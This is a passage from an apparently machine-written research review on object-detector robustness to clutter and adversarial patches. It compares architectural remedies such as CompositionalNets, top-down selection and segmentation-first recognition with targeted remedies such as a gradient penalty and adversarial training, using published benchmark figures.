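Of the tests run on these architectures, the pasted test is the most similar to the elephant experiment, because Wang and colleagues varied how much of the vehicle's *surroundings* they covered. In the next table, 60 to 80% of the vehicle is always hidden, and only the share of covered surroundings changes.

| Detector | 0–20% of surroundings | 20–40% | 40–60% |
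|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 46.3 | 36.1 | 27.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained with blanked-out patches | 54.2 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| CompositionalNet on Faster R-CNN's proposals, w = 0.5 | 46.2 | 48.0 | 46.9 |
| CompositionalNet with voting, w = 0.5 | 61.8 | 61.2 | 59.8 |
| CompositionalNet with voting, w = 0.2 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 68.2 |

Extra objects around the vehicle lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 19.3 points, but the voting detectors' scores by only 2 to 3. With 20 to 40% of the vehicle hidden, Faster R-CNN lost 5.2 points, while the CompositionalNet with w = 0.2 lost none. The context split can't be the main reason for the difference, because the version without it was just as stable. The templates and the occluder model seem to provide most of the protection.

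Wang and colleagues conclude that covered surroundings mislead the proposal network. The third row of the table doesn't fit that conclusion well, because a CompositionalNet that used the same kind of proposals lost hardly any accuracy. Faster R-CNN's classifier may therefore be the weaker part. Alternatively, that CompositionalNet may have found only the easier vehicles, which extra objects would affect less.

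The test differs from the elephant experiment in two important ways. Every image with pasted objects also had at least 20% of the vehicle hidden, so none of the results is for a fully visible vehicle with an object added nearby. The detectors were also limited to vehicle classes, so they never had to detect the pasted person or animal.

The design suggests that a distant elephant would have little effect, though nobody seems to have tested this. The features come from a layer of VGG-16 with a receptive field 100 pixels wide, so pixels more than about 50 pixels beyond a template's edge can't change its score. The corner templates also cover some of the area outside the box, so pixels further from the box can affect their scores, but something on the other side of a large room still can't. An elephant there could still interfere through NMS or by producing a false detection of its own.

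### Would it work for more than vehicles?

The detection tests cover only vehicles, six types in the pasted images, at a fixed size of 224 pixels. On a real street some cars are near and others far away, so a detector would have to apply its templates at several scales. Templates also suit rigid objects better than animals, because a cat's parts are in very different places when it sleeps and when it jumps. Kortylewski and colleagues mention animals as an area for improvement.

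Objects other than vehicles were tested only in classification. On 100 ImageNet categories, the CompositionalNet averaged 49.7% accuracy over four levels of occlusion, compared with 46.5% for a ResNeXt trained with blanked-out patches. On uncovered objects, the CompositionalNet was less accurate than the ResNeXt, at 94.2% compared with 97.1%. Its large advantage on vehicles may therefore not carry over to the 80 categories of COCO.

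A newer backbone did not help detection either. When Kortylewski and colleagues replaced VGG-16 with ResNeXt, the average score fell from 81.3 to 75.8 on the pasted images and from 72.4 to 70.9 on COCO. They suggest that ResNeXt's features already change less when something covers the object, which makes it harder for the occluder model to recognize the covered places. A transformer backbone would also remove the limit on distance, because it would mix features from the whole image before the templates could separate anything.

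The detection layer takes 0.3 seconds per image. That is much faster than R-CNN but much slower than the first YOLO, which processes about 13 images in that time.

### A second pass from the top down

Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a different remedy, the Selective Tuning model that Tsotsos and others had developed since the 1990s. In this model, the strongest signal from a first upward pass travels back down and weakens the responses around its object, so that a second upward pass carries a cleaner signal. Rosenfeld and colleagues expected this to reduce many of the failures they had found, but left it for future work.

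*STNet* (2017) applied part of the idea to ordinary CNNs. It starts at the top with a category, such as "dog", and works down layer by layer:

1. It finds which inputs contributed to the active unit and drops the weak ones.
2. It groups the remaining inputs that are next to each other and keeps the strongest group.
3. It divides the signal among the inputs in that group in proportion to their strength, and repeats the process one layer down.

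For example, if three neighbouring inputs contributed 5, 4 and 0.5, the method might drop the third and pass 56% of the signal to the first and 44% to the second. At the bottom of the network, the signal marks the pixels that mattered most for "dog", and a box around them gives the dog's location.

Mahdi Biparva, a doctoral student of Tsotsos, extended this work in his thesis, *Top-Down Selection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). The thesis includes examples in which the signal ended on an object that usually appears with the target. A network that recognizes skis mainly by the skier would probably send the signal to the skier. Top-down selection can therefore strengthen a learned association instead of removing it.

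One chapter tests whether selection reduces interference from the background. Biparva placed 28×28-pixel handwritten digits at random positions in 64×64-pixel images, so about four-fifths of each image was background. He then fine-tuned two small, older CNNs with an extra pass. The top-down signal started from the correct digit and gave each unit a value g between 0 and 1, and the next upward pass multiplied the unit's activity by 1 + g.

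This formula strengthens the digit and leaves the background unchanged. A fully selected unit with an activity of 0.6 rises to 1.2, while an unselected one stays at 0.6. The background becomes weaker only relative to the digit, which is a milder effect than the suppression in Tsotsos's original model.

After fine-tuning with the top-down pass, accuracy rose from 94.0% to 97.5% for one network and from 97.1% to 99.3% for the other. The fine-tuned networks also did better when Biparva filled the background with noise, gratings, squares or short lines, though fine-tuning made little difference with smooth blobs. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same networks for as long without the top-down pass. The extra pass also seems to have served mainly to train the network, so the result is little evidence of whether a detector benefits from a second look at a difficult scene.

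In *Priming Neural Networks*, Rosenfeld, Biparva and Tsotsos (2018) gave a detector a cue for what to look for, such as "horse", and used the cue to adjust the features in every layer. They compared this with running the detector normally and discarding every category except "horse". In one very noisy picture, the cued detector found a horse that the ordinary detector had missed, and which discarding the other categories therefore couldn't recover. Adjusting the early layers helped most.

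This is promising for the missing cup, because the cue changes the features before the detector loses the object. But something has to supply the cue, and trying all 80 COCO categories would take 80 passes per image. Cueing the detector to look for a cup might also make it report cups that aren't there. The experiments tested images with added noise, not added objects.

Selective Tuning has a similar difficulty. If the elephant suppresses the cup completely in the first pass, there is no cup signal at the top to send back down. A system could attend to the elephant first, suppress it and then look again, but it would need an extra pass down and another up for each object. With seven objects in an image, that makes about 15 passes instead of one. *Selective Segmentation Networks Using Top-Down Attention* (2020) partly addresses the problem of where to start, with a network that learns to predict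 which top-down signals to activate and uses them to outline objects.

Clutter tests of other recurrent networks, which process an image repeatedly, have mostly used simple drawings. The clearest example is the capsule networks that recovered in the crowding experiments, which also have not yet shown the same ability in photographs with an extra object.

### Outlining each object before naming it

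A detector could also outline every object first and then recognize each one separately. This improves on R-CNN's crops because an outline excludes the background inside the box. The zebra test slightly supports this approach, since the cat's label became correct when only the cat's pixels remained.

Object-centric models are designed to learn this separation inside the network. They usually have several "slots", each a list of numbers meant to describe one object. The model learns to reconstruct the image, or its features, from the slots, so no one has to label the objects. If the separation works, the slot for the cup contains no information about the elephant.

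*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary segmentation models, which outline objects, now keep objects apart better than slot models do. The researchers compared both approaches on computer-generated scenes with realistic objects. For each object, they took the IoU of the best-matching outline, then averaged the results. In scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot model scored 29.9, while the segmentation models HQES and Segment Anything scored 63.8 and 69.7. Neither segmentation model had trained on these scenes.

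The comparison somewhat favours the segmentation models because they were trained on images with labelled outlines, while slot models must discover objects without such labels. This difference hardly matters to someone who only wants a more reliable detector.

Rubinstein and colleagues then used the outlines for recognition. Their method, OCCAM, replaces everything outside an outline with grey, crops and enlarges the object, and runs a classifier on it. Another version keeps the surroundings but adds a fourth value to each pixel to mark the object, so the classifier can still use some context.

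OCCAM was tested on photographs with misleading backgrounds. On the background images of ImageNet-D, a difficult benchmark, it scored 78.5% with outlines from HQES and 71.5% with outlines from a slot model. LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about whole images, scored 73.3%. On some easier benchmarks, OCCAM scored at or near 100%.

These tests have one correct label per image, so OCCAM must also choose which outline to classify. One of its two selection methods picks the outline with the highest probability for the *correct* label. Rubinstein and colleagues use it to measure how good the separated objects are and say it isn't meant for practical use. It can greatly inflate results. If an image has ten outlines and two possible labels, a classifier that guesses at random will give at least one outline the correct label in 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9% of cases. The other method uses how certain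 a group of classifiers is about each outline, which a real system could do.

A detector reports every object, so it wouldn't have to choose one. But it would have to reject outlines of shadows, reflections and parts of objects, and each one it failed to reject would become a false alarm. It would also have to run the classifier once for each outline, or about 24 times for a scene with 23 objects and a background.

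The UrbanCars benchmark places misleading objects and backgrounds around cars. OCCAM scores 100% on it, which is encouraging, but the test only requires naming the car, not finding everything in the scene. It also doesn't compare the same photograph with and without the added object.

For the elephant problem, most of the uncertainty is in the outlining step. Once the cup has its own outline, the elephant can't affect how the classifier names it. But the segmentation model processes the whole image, so the elephant could change or remove the cup's outline. To measure how often this happens, one could paste an elephant into images of rooms and compare the outlines of the untouched objects before and after. This test would need no labels.

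## How do the remedies compare when tested against the same attack?

Only one study seems to have tested both kinds of remedy against the same attack, and a targeted remedy did best. Saha and colleagues found that YOLOv2 had a higher mAP under attack when they trained it with a penalty on outside influence than when they narrowed its filters. But when other researchers tried the penalty on a newer detector, accuracy fell both with and without a patch.

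### A patch in the corner

Saha and colleagues optimised patches to make YOLOv2 miss every object of one chosen category, such as cars, in photographs from PASCAL VOC. The patch was in a corner of the image, covered less than 6% of it and touched no object of that category, so if a car disappeared from the output, pixels outside the car must have caused it.

They also removed false detections on the patch itself, because these would lower AP even if the patch hid nothing. Suppose the detector finds all three cars in a test but also reports a "car" on the patch, with higher confidence than it gives the real cars. Precision at the three hits is then 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 instead of 1, so the simple version of AP falls from 100 to 64.

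The patches reduced mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. When the researchers put a white patch, random noise or an ordinary object in the same place, mAP stayed at about 76, so almost all of the 20-point loss came from the optimised pattern rather than from having something extra in the corner.

The ordinary-object control resembles the elephant experiment on a smaller scale. Ordinary objects lowered the unmodified detector's score by only about a point. This fits the finding that a transplanted object seldom has much effect on objects it doesn't cover, although an average score can hide changes in individual pictures. It also means that no remedy could have gained much against ordinary objects in this test.

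The researchers made new patches for each defended detector. Reusing the patches made for the original YOLOv2 would have been too easy a test, because a patch made for one network often works poorly on another. In *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) found that patches made for RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, did not transfer well to YOLOv3. A retrained detector could therefore resist the old patches just because its weights had changed.

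### How the gradient penalty works

The most successful remedy was an extra term in the training loss, which rewards the detector for relying on features inside an object's box. For each detection, training does the following:

1. Calculate how strongly the features at each position of a feature map affect the detection, using the derivative of its score.
2. Divide these values by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
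3. Add up the shares that lie inside the box. The higher this total, the lower the penalty.

The table shows an invented feature map with four cells, two inside the box and two outside. The first row is the starting point, and the others show three ways training might change the network.

| Change | Inside, cell 1 | Inside, cell 2 | Outside, cell 3 | Outside, cell 4 | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
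| None | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| All influence halved | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Outside influence halved or more | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 80% |
| Inside influence increased | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 80% |

The second row shows why the values have to add up to 1. Otherwise, the network could reduce the penalty by making its scores less sensitive to everything, including the object.

In the last row, the share of influence inside the box rises to 80%, although the cells outside it affect the score as much as before. The penalty therefore limits outside influence only relative to inside influence, and a patch that affects the outside cells strongly enough could still change the detection.

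The penalty also works on features rather than pixels, so if a patch outside the box changes a feature inside it, the penalty treats the effect as coming from inside the box.

### The ranking depends on the measure

Saha and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with narrower filters, training on out-of-place objects, and adversarial training, in which the detector learns from images containing optimised patches. The table gives mAP, and its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

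| Detector | No patch | With patch | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 | 73% |
| Later layers narrowed to 1×1 filters | 59.55 | 59.57 | −0.02 | 100% |
| Training on out-of-place objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 | 92% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 | 85% |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.00 | 72% |

The patch did not reduce the accuracy of the narrowed network, the only architectural remedy, presumably because most of its detections could no longer use information from the corner. But this network was so much less accurate to begin with that the unmodified detector came within about 3 points of it even under attack.

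With the gradient penalty, the detector lost 11 points of mAP under attack but still scored higher than with any other remedy. On images without a patch, the penalty lowered mAP by only 0.76 points, which was also the best result among the remedies. It was therefore the best remedy in this test, regardless of how often attacks occur.

Whether the penalty is better than no remedy depends on what share of the images contain a patch. The penalty lowers mAP by 0.76 points on all images, attacked or not, but makes the drop caused by a patch 9.36 points smaller than the unmodified detector's. If mAP on a mix of images is roughly the weighted average of mAP on attacked and clean images, the penalty breaks even with no remedy when about 8% of the images (0.76/9.36) contain a patch.

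Training on out-of-place objects greatly reduced the accuracy the detector lost to the patch, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 11 points. Ghiasi and colleagues found that copy-paste training usually raises accuracy on ordinary images, so the loss may come from how these training images were made. Under attack, this detector scored less than a point higher than the narrowed one, a gap that another training run might reverse.

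Adversarial training provided almost no protection. The adversarially trained detector lost 20.00 points under the patch attack, about as much as the unmodified detector, and it started from a lower score.

One possible reason is that the patches used in training were too weak. Chiang and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on INRIA, a small set of photographs of people, with patches from 30-step searches. The detector's AP was 77.8 against new 30-step patches but only 48.6 against 100-step patches. If Saha and colleagues tested with a longer search than they trained with, their detector may have had the same problem.

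### Filters that an attacker can allow for

The two run-time defences that Saha and colleagues tried, a blurring filter and a patch detector, both failed against adaptive attacks.

An attacker trying to get past a blurring filter can include the blur in every step of the search, which favours patterns that survive it. Chiang and colleagues tested a related idea against LGS, the filter that smooths abrupt changes between pixels. On COCO, YOLOv3 protected by LGS had an mAP of 44.2 with ordinary patches and 39.5 with patches optimised to be smooth. The smooth patches did less harm to the unprotected detector, however, which had an mAP of 35.6 with them and 26.1 with ordinary patches.

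A patch detector also makes the attacker's search harder because it usually gives a yes-or-no answer for each pixel. A tiny change to the patch rarely changes that answer, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show how to change the patch. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard workaround. The attacker keeps the yes-or-no answer when running the system, but replaces it with a smooth curve when calculating how to change the pixels.

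Xu and colleagues used this attack on their own patch detector, which fills suspicious pixels with an average colour. In a test on classifying ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 75.6% against patches designed without considering the patch detector and 55.5% against patches designed to evade it, compared with 14.4% for an unprotected classifier. They had trained their patch detector on patches made to evade it, which probably explains why it held up better than the one Saha and colleagues tested. A patch detector can therefore still help when the attacker knows about it, but testing it only on patches designed without considering it gives little indication of whether it will.

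### Could a better attack change the ranking?

The gradient penalty was tested against patches made specifically for it, but the search that made them relied on gradients, which the penalty changes. A detector trained to have relatively small gradients outside the box may guide the search poorly, so the search could miss a harmful patch. This problem is called gradient masking.

Small gradients alone don't necessarily stop an attack. Projected gradient descent, the common method that Xu and colleagues describe, moves each pixel by a fixed step and uses only the sign of the derivative to choose the direction, so halving every derivative makes no difference. Derivatives that are zero, or that point the wrong way for all but the tiniest changes, would still mislead the attack.

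Several checks could reveal gradient masking. Researchers could run the search for longer and from several starting patterns, or use a search that needs only the detector's output. They could also test the penalised YOLOv2 with patches made for the unmodified version. If those did more harm than patches made for the penalised detector, that would show that its gradients are misleading. The penalty leads the narrowed network by 5.27 points, so a moderately better attack could put the narrowed network ahead.

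A better search for patch patterns helps an attacker less against the network with the narrowed receptive field, because no pattern can change a detection's score if the patch is outside that detection's receptive field. The patch could then affect the detection only through non-maximum suppression (NMS), by producing a false detection that overlaps the real one.

### One detector, one corner and a crude redesign

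This protection depends on distance, and Saha and colleagues tested only one patch position, a corner, which is usually far from the object. Xiang and colleagues separate patches that are far from an object, close to it and on top of it, because an attacker may not be able to reach all three positions. A patch right beside a car could still fall within the narrowed network's receptive field, and it might also affect features inside the car's box that the gradient penalty doesn't discourage the detector from using. It isn't clear which remedy this would weaken more.

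The architectural remedy was also crude. A 3×3 filter has nine weights for each input feature and a 1×1 filter has one, so each narrowed layer kept only a ninth of its weights. The 17-point drop on ordinary images could come from the reduced capacity, the missing context, or both.

A control using 3×3 filters with a third as many input and output features would separate these explanations. Each layer would also have a ninth of the original weights, since 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but would still mix neighbouring positions. If a detector built from such layers also scored about 60, lack of capacity would explain most of the loss.

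PatchGuard, a later image classifier, combines small receptive fields with a secure way of adding up the evidence from each region, and *DetectorGuard* (2021) credits it with the best protection against patches at the time. CompositionalNets, which treat an object as a set of parts, would also be a stronger candidate than the narrowed YOLOv2. The comparison included neither, so that model's result is weak evidence of what a good architectural remedy could achieve.

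The detector is also old. *DetectorGuard* objected in 2021 that the penalty had been tried only on YOLOv2 and might not work on other detectors. In DETR and its successors, a patch can also act through attention, and nobody seems to have tested whether the penalty limits this effect.

### A later test of the gradient penalty

Chiang and colleagues tested the penalty on another detector, YOLOv3, as one of four defences. Their own defence, APM, is a small network that learns to mask patches before the image reaches the detector. The table gives mAP on COCO and how many steps the attacker's search ran.

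| Defence | No patch | Random noise | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 48.1 | 34.7 | 26.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 34.9 | 31.2 | 20.2 | 15.7 |
| LGS | 48.9 | 45.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial training | 51.6 | 49.4 | 45.4 | 41.9 |
| APM | 52.0 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 46.8 |

The penalty came last in every column. It lowered the score by 17.4 points before any attack, compared with 0.76 in the original study. The optimised patches also did slightly more relative damage to the penalised detector, whose mAP fell by 50% from random noise to a 30-step patch, compared with 46% for the undefended detector.

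Unlike in the original attack, each 80-by-80-pixel patch appeared at a random position, so it could cover part of an object. Chiang and colleagues argue that the penalty does harm in such cases because it trains the detector to focus on the inside of the box, where the patch is. Their INRIA test was even less suited to the penalty, since every person had a patch on them. AP fell to zero with the penalty and to 0.5 without it.

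This explanation is less convincing on COCO, because a patch of that size at a random position would leave many objects untouched, and the penalty should have helped with those. A separate score for the untouched objects would show whether it did, but the published table combines them with the objects the patch touched.

Overlap also can't explain the loss on images without a patch. Chiang and colleagues attribute that loss to limited receptive fields, but the penalty doesn't shrink them. The loss could also come from too heavy a penalty or from a poor fit with a detector that was already fully trained. On INRIA, the loss without a patch was only 2.3 points. The test is a reason to doubt that the penalty works everywhere, but it doesn't refute the original result, because the researchers who ran it were proposing a rival defence and had implemented the penalty themselves.

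The other rows aren't a fair ranking either. The researchers computed the patches for LGS on unfiltered images, but accounted for APM's mask when computing the patches for APM. Training for both APM and the adversarially trained detector also used the same type of patch as the test.

### Does adversarial training work after all?

In the same table, adversarial training raised mAP under the 30-step attack from 26.1 to 41.9, although it had not helped YOLOv2. Xu and colleagues also found that it helped on PASCAL VOC, where it raised AP under attack from 10.9 to 31.9 at an IoU of 0.5 and lowered AP on ordinary images only from 76.4 to 75.1. The 31.9 is still far below the 68.8 they reached by erasing each patch using its exact location.

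Adversarial training can also teach a detector to depend on context in a new way. On INRIA, the adversarially trained YOLOv3 scored 88.9 on ordinary photographs and 95.4 when each person had a patch of random noise on them. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned to treat a patch as a sign of a person, since every person in its adversarial training images had one.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reduce a related risk by placing each training patch at a random point within the object's box, so that its position doesn't reveal the box's edges. They divide the patch into small squares and keep the half whose pixels affect the loss most. They then add faint noise to the whole image. They reuse gradients that training already calculates, so the method needs about as much computation as normal training.

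A Faster R-CNN trained in this way detected people with an AP of 60.2 and 56.4 against two clothing patterns designed to hide the wearer. These scores are evidence that adversarial training can protect detectors much better than the YOLOv2 result suggests. But the method's strong patches were always inside the boxes, and the clothing was on the people, so the scores don't show whether the method would protect a car from a patch in the corner.

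### No second comparison of both kinds

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison of architectural and targeted remedies against a patch that touches no object. All four defences that Chiang and colleagues tested were targeted.

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues comes somewhat closer, because one of its 11 defences, DetectorGuard, contains a network with small receptive fields. On YOLOv3 with one patch per image, DetectorGuard had an AP of 68.5 for people, about the same as ObjectSeeker and well below the best filters. However, the patches were on the people, where a small receptive field can't exclude them. DetectorGuard was also designed to raise an alarm rather than restore the missing box, so AP is an awkward measure of how well it works.

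*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested patches on and next to vehicles seen from above. It recommends training defences on both placements because they affect different features. It used only YOLOv3 and left defences to future work.
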